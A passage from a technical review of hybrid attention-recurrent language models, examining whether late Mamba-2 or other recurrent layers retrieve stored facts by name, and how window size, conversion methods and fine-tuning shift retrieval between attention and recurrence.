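| Nemotron-Nano-12B-v2 | 4 | × 1.0 | × 1.0 | 27% |
| Nemotron-H-47B | 5 | × 1.0 | × 1.0 | 27% |
| RecurrentGemma-9B | 2 | × 1.0 | × 1.0 | 40% |

In the first four models, the rewritten memory moved the odds towards the kitchen in nearly every set of facts. In the other three, it had no measurable effect. The kitchen came out ahead in 27% to 40% of cases, close to the one third expected by chance among three places.

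A factor of 2.7 rarely changes the answer, because attention has usually put the garden several logits ahead by this point. A lead of 4 logits means odds of about 55 to 1 for the garden over the kitchen. Dividing by 2.7 leaves about 20 to 1, so the model still answers "garden". In Nemotron-H-8B, the exchange lowered overall accuracy by only 2.8 points.

The researchers therefore also removed the last attention layer's contribution at the final token. The factor in Nemotron-H-8B rose to about 3.5, and the place in the rewritten memory replaced the garden as the top-ranked answer in an additional 22% of the sets of facts. The increase was smaller in the other models, at 1.4% in Nemotron-3-Nano, 4.4% in Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 and 11% in Granite-4.0-H-Small. The retrieval therefore doesn't depend on the last attention layer's lookup, and is sometimes strong enough to decide the answer without it.

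### Does the memory respond to the name?

Rewriting a memory could change the odds for reasons unrelated to Alice, so the experimenters also swapped the places of two people whom the question doesn't involve. In Nemotron-H-8B, this changed the odds by a factor of only 1.06, compared with 2.7 when the swap involved Alice. Granite-4.0-H-Small and Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 gave similar results.

The layers might also retrieve by line number. In the main experiment, Alice's new place is on the same line as her old one, so a lookup by line would give the same result as a lookup by name. To separate the two, the researchers moved the facts to different lines, so that Alice's new place was on another person's line and her old line held a third place.

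| Comparison | Nemotron-H-8B | Granite-4.0-H-Small |
|---|---|---|
| Place stored for the name, over place on the old line | × 1.9 | × 1.4 |
| Place stored for the name, over the test prompt's answer | × 2.4 | × 1.5 |
| Place on the old line, over the test prompt's answer | × 1.3 | × 1.1 |

The name mattered more than the line in 98% of the sets of facts in both models. The place on the old line also gained a little. We would expect this from a Mamba-2 state, which a query can search by key. Here the query comes from a name that the model inferred.

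The effect also appeared in all four models when the researchers wrote the facts as a paragraph instead of a list. Prompts that confuse the model do not explain the effect, since in Nemotron-H-8B the factor was about 2.9 for the facts on which the model answered all the relevant prompts correctly and 2.6 for the rest. The altered activations were no more unusual at the final layer than those of normal runs.

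In these four models, recurrent layers match a query against stored entries and return a value, so the claim that only attention layers retrieve is false even on the narrow reading. The evidence comes from generated lists of facts, and nobody has yet tested whether the same layers do this in natural text.

### Which hybrids do this?

The result for RecurrentGemma-9B is the easiest to explain, because its recurrent state stores no keys for a query to match. But the other two models without the effect have Mamba-2 layers, as do the four models with it. Nemotron-H-47B also has the same number of recurrent layers after its last attention layer as Nemotron-H-8B.

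Nemotron-H-47B and Nemotron-Nano-12B-v2 answer about 90% or more of the word prompts correctly, compared with about 70% for Nemotron-H-8B. More accurate models might finish the lookup earlier and leave nothing for the last layers to do. However, Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 answers about 87% correctly and still shows the effect, so accuracy is at best part of the explanation.

Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 is also the most puzzling case, because NVIDIA made it by pruning and distilling Nemotron-Nano-12B-v2, which lacks the effect. Kale and colleagues conclude that neither the pretraining data nor the architecture family determines whether a hybrid retrieves in this way. But the smaller model has eight recurrent layers after its last attention layer, while its parent has four. Pruning may have forced some recurrent layers to take over work that attention layers did in the parent. Bick and colleagues suggest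 something similar for their distilled hybrids, where large recurrent states often compensate for missing retrieval heads. No experiment has tested this explanation for the Nemotron pair.

Even within one model, the effect depends on what the model has to retrieve. Nemotron-H-8B shows no effect when room numbers replace the places, although it answers those prompts more accurately. Length doesn't seem to explain the difference. Each room number takes three tokens and each place only one, but one-token numbers still changed the odds by a factor of only about 1.01, and numbers written as words by about 1.04. Granite-4.0-H-Small retrieves numbers weakly, with a factor of 1.07. It is unclear why places are easier.

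### Why did other tests find no retrieval?

Michalak and Abreu found almost no retrieval in hybrids with attention switched off, and Afendulev and colleagues found almost none when a model kept only its recurrent state. These results differ from Kale and colleagues' partly because the teams measured different things. Michalak and Abreu looked for key phrases in the generated text, and Afendulev and colleagues checked whether the first word of the reply was correct. If the recurrent state raises the probability of the correct word from 0.1% to 0.27%, the word's odds rise by a factor of 2.7, but a model that always writes its most likely word will still score zero.

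The interventions also differ. Kale and colleagues left attention running, so the recurrent layers after it received a well-formed query, whereas emptying the KV cache may give those layers a query they cannot use. Afendulev and colleagues' swap experiment avoids this problem, and the value still came from the cache almost every time. That is compatible with the new result, because in Kale and colleagues' normal runs the model also usually gave the answer from attention.

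The studies have few models in common, but their results agree where they overlap. RecurrentGemma-9B retrieved nothing without attention in Michalak and Abreu's test, and rewriting its recurrent memory has no effect. The memory test in its present form cannot be run on Qwen3.5 or Falcon-H1, the two model families that Afendulev and colleagues studied most closely, because neither has recurrent layers after its last attention layer. Qwen3.5 ends with an attention layer, and Falcon-H1 has attention in every layer. The test could be run on Jamba-Mini, which ends with four Mamba layers, but Kale and colleagues did not include that model.

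The late recurrent layers also matter little for accuracy in normal use. In Qwen3.5-9B, *Who Asks, Who Answers* found little effect from removing the recurrent blocks after the first reading layer. In Nemotron-H-8B, Kale and colleagues replaced the final-token outputs of the five late Mamba-2 layers with their averages, and accuracy on the word task fell by 2.5 points. Doing the same to five earlier recurrent layers lowered accuracy by 7.6 points. When they set the late layers' outputs to zero instead, accuracy fell by 19 points. Zeroing can therefore greatly exaggerate how much a model relies on a layer's contribution. This is a reason for caution about Michalak and Abreu's results, because they zeroed the outputs of attention heads.

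Afendulev and colleagues conclude that the recurrent state "does not function as an addressable memory for retrieval". This is too strong as a general statement about hybrids, because in four of them the state returns what the prompt stored under a particular name. It may still be true of the models they tested. They could check by having a model read one of two dictionaries that differ only in the queried value, keeping the recurrent state but emptying the attention cache, and then comparing the logits of the two values. A consistent shift towards the value in the dictionary the model read would show that the recurrent layers retrieve something, even if every answer is wrong.

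## Does training decide how the work is divided?

A hybrid's layer types limit what each layer can do, but within those limits training strongly influences which layers retrieve information. Comparing the two Nemotron-Nano models suggests this, since only the pruned and distilled one has late recurrent layers that look up places. Experiments that keep the design fixed and change how the model learns provide better evidence.

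### Shorter attention windows, better recurrent memory

Cabannes, Beck and colleagues (2025), in *Short window attention enables long-term memorization*, trained hybrids that alternate sliding-window attention with xLSTM layers, whose recurrent state is a gated matrix. Each model had 1.4 billion parameters and trained on 150 billion tokens, in sequences of 16,000. The models differed only in their attention window, which ranged from 128 to 2,048 tokens.

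The model with the shortest window was best at finding needles. Averaged over all needle tests and text lengths, it scored 16 points, or 89%, higher than the model with the longest window, so the two averages must have been about 34% and 18%. In texts of 131,000 tokens, the models with shorter windows found a single needle about 30% of the time, while the model with the 2,048-token window almost never did. Twelve attention layers with a 128-token window can pass information across at most about 1,500 tokens, so the recurrent layers must have carried the information about nearly all of these needles.

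The researchers think this happens because a long attention window covers most of what a model needs to predict the next token. Attention is more precise, so the model learns to use it, and the recurrent layers get little training in retaining information. Perplexity doesn't reveal this problem. On code, it was slightly better with the longest window (2.52) than with the shortest (2.55). De and colleagues had also found that longer windows were better for Griffin, but they compared them by perplexity alone.

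A long window might instead interfere with the recurrent layers while the model is running. To test this, Cabannes and colleagues trained another model with a window that switched at random between 128 and 2,048 tokens, then fixed the window at 2,048 for the last tenth of training. They also repeated the comparison with Gated DeltaNet in place of xLSTM. The last column gives results on BABILong, a set of questions about facts hidden in the text of books.

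| Window in training | xLSTM: perplexity on code | xLSTM: short tests (%) | Gated DeltaNet: several needles (%) | Gated DeltaNet: BABILong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 2.551 | 39.8 | 40.6 | 3.7 |
| Random, then 2,048 | 2.502 | 40.8 | 40.9 | 7.2 |
| 2,048 | 2.523 | 40.9 | 28.8 | 9.0 |

The models in the last two rows have the same layers and window at test time. Only their weights differ, so the 12-point gap on the needle test comes from what the layers learned. The xLSTM hybrids showed the same pattern at 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters.

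Models with better needle scores did not always use long texts better. On BABILong, the Gated DeltaNet hybrid did best when its window was long throughout training, although all three scores were very low.

Long windows also harmed long-range recall when the researchers replaced the recurrent layers with full-attention layers. Neglect therefore affects more than recurrent layers, and may affect any long-range component trained beside one that already handles most of the text. By the same reasoning, full attention could cause even greater neglect of recurrent layers, because it can reach the whole text. Cabannes and colleagues did not train that combination.

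### Converted models that ignore their recurrent part

A hybrid can also score well while hardly using its recurrent part. Benfeghoul, Delgado and colleagues (2025), in *Untangling Component Imbalance in Hybrid Linear Attention Conversion Methods*, found this in models made with LoLCATs, a cheap method for converting trained transformers. LoLCATs replaces full attention in each layer with two parts: attention over a short window, and linear attention, a simple kind of recurrent memory. In the researchers' own version, the window covers 64 tokens, the recurrent part handles everything before them, and the layer averages the two outputs:

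$$o_t=\tfrac12\,o_t^{\text{window}}+\tfrac12\,o_t^{\text{recurrent}}$$

The researchers switched off each part in two models they had converted themselves and in one released with LoLCATs. The table gives average accuracy on six short tests of knowledge and common sense, including MMLU and HellaSwag. Guessing would give about 33%.

| Parts switched on | Mistral-7B (%) | Llama-3-8B (%) | Llama-3.1-8B, released model (%) |
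|---|---|---|---|
| Original transformer | 68.3 | 71.3 | 73.0 |
| Window and recurrence | 65.5 | 67.6 | 71.1 |
| Window only | 65.6 | 66.1 | 71.5 |
| Recurrence only | 34.8 | 33.6 | 34.0 |
| Neither | 34.4 | 34.2 | 33.9 |

Two of the three models did slightly better without their recurrent part. In the third, Llama-3-8B, the recurrent part added 1.5 points, mostly from HellaSwag. The window accounted for nearly all of the transformer's abilities that the models kept, but a reader who saw only the second row could credit the recurrent part.

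Benfeghoul and colleagues traced the problem to the first stage of conversion, which trains the recurrent part so that the combined output matches the original attention output. If the original output is 10 and the window alone gives 9, the recurrent part must give 11 for the average of the two to be right, so it learns to correct the window's error rather than reproduce the original output. When they trained the recurrent part to match the original output by itself, Mistral-7B scored 47.2% with recurrence alone after this stage, compared with 35.4% under the combined objective. The change helped the Llama models much less.

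This also means the "recurrence only" row is weak evidence of neglect, because a part trained to make corrections may fail alone but still be useful in combination. The "window only" row is better evidence, but it comes from short questions. In the Mistral conversion, accuracy on WinoGrande, a test of what a pronoun refers to, was 68.35% both with and without the recurrent part. The questions probably fit inside the window, leaving the recurrent part nothing to process.

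The researchers tried three remedies. The first trains the recurrent part alone and adds the window afterwards. The second, HedgeCATs, also trains the recurrent part alone first, then briefly fine-tunes both parts together. The third switches the window off at random during fine-tuning, 90% of the time in the first pass through the data, 75% in the second and 50% after that. The differences are easiest to see on HellaSwag, which has longer passages.

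| Conversion of Mistral-7B | Six tests, both parts (%) | Six tests, window only (%) | HellaSwag, both parts (%) | HellaSwag, window only (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoLCATs | 65.5 | 65.6 | 71.3 | 70.6 |
| Window added afterwards | 66.0 | 61.7 | 70.6 | 51.2 |
| HedgeCATs, one pass | 65.9 | 65.1 | 71.1 | 65.9 |
| Random switching, five passes | 66.3 | 64.0 | 71.1 | 61.5 |

All three remedies made the model depend more on its recurrent part, but total accuracy rose by less than one point. This dependence faded with further fine-tuning. Under random switching, HellaSwag accuracy with the window alone was 53.8% after one pass and 61.5% after five.

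Removing the recurrent part from Benfeghoul and colleagues' models lowers their HellaSwag scores, possibly because that part had been making up for the missing first few tokens rather than remembering the text. Transformers learn to put surplus attention weight on the first tokens, and performance collapses once those tokens leave the window. In *Sliding-window beats linear attention*, Jolicoeur-Martineau, Cameron and colleagues (2026) took ordinary transformers and, without any training, let each token attend only to the first 4 tokens and the 60 most recent ones. These transformers retained 99.0% of their average score on the same six tests, though with worked examples for MMLU, while LoLCATs models retained 97.5%. A base version of Mistral-7B scored 80.6% on HellaSwag this way, compared with 81.2% with full attention.

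Longer texts are a better test of whether the recurrent part retains anything. On one 4,000-token needle test, Llama-3.1-8B scored 99.8% with full attention and 19.6% when it could attend only to the first tokens and a 256-token window. The LoLCATs version, with the same window, scored 2.2%, so its recurrent part was evidently not retaining the needle.

Recurrent layers can do more when there is no attention window alongside them. QRWKV7, a purely recurrent conversion of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, solved 29.6% of the GSM8K maths problems. The original transformer solved 75.6%, but it solved none when restricted to 64 tokens. The missing window is not the only difference between QRWKV7 and LoLCATs, because QRWKV7 also had roughly ten times as much conversion training and uses a more advanced recurrence.

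### How much does Qwen3.5 use each memory?

The models in those experiments had attention windows, but a similar imbalance exists in hybrids with full attention. Lee and colleagues, who found the double dissociation in Qwen3.5, also measured how much its 4-billion-parameter version relies on each memory when it answers questions about a document. The documents in their six question sets average 84,000 tokens. As in Afendulev and colleagues' split-prefill experiments, all layers stay on, but information from the document can reach the question only through attention (the attention-only condition) or only through the recurrent state (the recurrent-only condition). Lee and colleagues add a comparison of the same model after different kinds of fine-tuning.

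| Fine-tuning | Normal (%) | Attention-only (%) | Recurrent-only (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.2 | 20.2 | 5.1 |
| Standard | 34.6 | 25.0 | 5.0 |
| Standard, plus practice with recurrence only | 38.5 | 23.7 | 22.8 |
| Standard, plus practice with attention only | 35.6 | 28.0 | 11.3 |

Before fine-tuning, the model kept two thirds of its accuracy when only attention could reach the document, and one sixth when only the recurrent state could. Missing information may not explain all of the 10 points lost in the attention-only condition, because an empty recurrent state can disrupt a lookup even when the answer is in the attention cache.

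Standard fine-tuning on 12,000 questions improved normal and attention-only accuracy by similar amounts but did not change recurrent-only accuracy. Similarly, in a text adventure game, the model's success rate rose from 27% to 78.5% in normal runs and from 6% to 52% with attention only, but just from 2.5% to 4% with recurrence only.

To change this, Lee and colleagues added a second loss. For each training question, the model also had to predict the answer in the recurrent-only condition, and training minimised a weighted sum:

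$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{standard}}+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{recurrent-only}}$$

They set $\lambda$ to 0.25 and halved the number of training steps so the extra runs would not increase total computation. Recurrent-only accuracy rose to 22.8%, while attention-only accuracy stayed close to its level after standard fine-tuning. Some of the rise may come from practice at answering with the document hidden from attention, which is unnatural for the original model. But normal accuracy also rose, to 38.5%, which would not have happened if the model had merely adapted to the restriction.

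Training with attention only produced a smaller total gain, but it more than doubled recurrent-only accuracy, to 11.3%. This is hard to explain if such training affects only the attention pathway.

The benefits depended on the length of the text. Recurrent-only practice raised accuracy on NarrativeQA, which asks about whole stories, from 24.4% to 33.7%. On DROP, which has short passages, recurrent-only practice lowered accuracy from 48.6% to 46.9%, while attention-only practice raised it to 54.0%. The effect isn't limited to Gated DeltaNet, since recurrent-only practice also raised average accuracy over the six sets from 31.0% to 36.2% in Nemotron-H-4B, which uses Mamba-2 layers.

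### Copied and inferred answers

Lee and colleagues also divided the questions by whether the correct answer appears word for word in the document. With attention only, Qwen3.5-4B before fine-tuning kept 63% of its normal accuracy when the answer appeared word for word and 46% when the model had to infer it. It kept 60% on questions that need one piece of evidence and 50% on those that need several. The researchers conclude that attention matters more for copying a detail, and the recurrent state matters more for inferring an answer or combining evidence.

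The conclusion is plausible, but these are single dissociations, and inferring an answer may just be the more fragile task. Recurrent-only scores for the same groups would be a better test. If the recurrent state is specialised for inference, the recurrent-only model should keep a larger share of its accuracy on inferred answers than on copied ones. The grouping is also rough, because a short answer such as a number can appear in a long document by chance.

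### Fine-tuning that damages the lookup

Later training can weaken the attention layers' part of the work too. In *Attention Amnesia in Hybrid LLMs*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the hybrids HypeNet and Jet-Nemotron on chain-of-thought data (problems with step-by-step solutions). These hybrids are converted transformers that keep a few full-attention layers. Fine-tuning made them much better at maths but often worse at finding needles in long texts. They still scored close to 100% on the easiest of three needle tests, and the losses appeared on the other two.

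Zhou and colleagues undid part of the damage without further training by restoring the attention layers' weight matrices $W_Q$ and $W_K$ from before fine-tuning. These matrices multiply each token's vector $h$ to produce the queries and keys that determine which tokens the layer attends to. The researchers left all other weights, including the value matrix $W_V$, as they were after fine-tuning.

| Model, needle test and text length | Before fine-tuning (%) | After (%) | With old $W_Q$ and $W_K$ (%) |
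|---|---|---|---|
| HypeNet-2B, test 2, 128,000 tokens | 88.0 | 48.4 | 83.2 |
| HypeNet-5B, test 3, 256,000 tokens | 75.2 | 65.4 | 76.4 |
| HypeNet-9B, test 2, 256,000 tokens | 67.2 | 9.4 | 19.6 |
| HypeNet-9B, test 3, 256,000 tokens | 52.0 | 22.8 | 42.6 |
| Jet-Nemotron-2B, test 2, 32,000 tokens | 95.6 | 57.8 | 64.6 |

The models kept most of their gains in maths. Fine-tuning raised HypeNet-9B's accuracy on GSM8K from 15.3% to 62.3%, and it was still 59.3% after the repair. Restoring $W_V$ instead lowered HypeNet-2B's score in the first row further, to 36.6%, so the benefit depends on which part of the fine-tuning is undone.

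Zhou and colleagues argue that step-by-step solutions train attention mainly on short distances, since each step usually depends on the few before it. They measured how strongly training pushes on the attention score between two tokens and found that the push falls off roughly exponentially with distance. They also offer a proof that the push must fall off this way, at a rate set by how quickly the steps of a solution become independent of one another. The proof has a gap, though the measurement does not depend on it. The proof limits the size of the average push and then treats this as a limit on the average size of a push, but pushes of +1 and −1 average to 0 while their average size is 1.

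Training probably damages distant lookups because they share the same two matrices with near lookups, so changes that help with the previous step also alter where the layer attends in a long text. A weak training signal from distant pairs would not cause this damage by itself.

The type of training data also matters. After ordinary instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, HypeNet-9B's score on the second test at 256,000 tokens rose from 67.2% to 78.4%. After fine-tuning on step-by-step solutions to coding problems, the score fell to 22.4%, and restoring the two matrices raised it to 45.0%.

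These results support the necessity claim for converted hybrids, because changing only which tokens the attention layers attend to can restore much of the lost recall. But HypeNet-9B recovered only about a sixth of its loss on the second test, so other weights must have contributed to the rest. Fine-tuning also changed the recurrent layers, which write part of the vector $h$ from which attention computes its queries and keys, so the old $W_Q$ and $W_K$ may no longer fit $h$. Restoring the recurrent layers' old weights together with these two matrices would test this.

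### What can a single checkpoint show about an architecture?

A single checkpoint, meaning one saved set of a model's weights, can show that an architecture allows a behaviour. For example, Nemotron-H-8B shows that late Mamba-2 layers in a hybrid can look up an item by name. A failure is weaker evidence about the architecture. Qwen3.5-4B's recurrent-only accuracy of 5% could have been mistaken for a limit of Gated DeltaNet layers, but the same layers reached 23% after a modest amount of extra training.

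To show that an architecture cannot do something, researchers need an argument that holds for every possible set of weights. The counting argument for copying and the limit on how far a stack of attention windows can pass information both meet this standard. Most statements about the division of labour do not, because they describe what hybrids tend to learn. Testing a tendency requires several models that differ in their random starting weights, training text and objective. The models must also differ in design choices other than layer type, since recall moved from attention to recurrence in Cheng and colleagues' small hybrids when the recurrent state was stronger.

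Agreement between separately trained models is better evidence than a result from any single checkpoint. In all nine hybrids that Afendulev and colleagues tested, from several developers, the retrieved value came from the attention cache, not the recurrent state. But developers train models in broadly similar ways, mostly by predicting the next token with full attention available throughout, so the agreement could reflect the training as much as the layers. One test would be to train a hybrid from scratch with its full attention randomly limited to a short window, as Cabannes and colleagues did with their longer windows, and then repeat the cache swap. If the retrieved value still followed the cache in every trial, the layer types would be the more likely cause.
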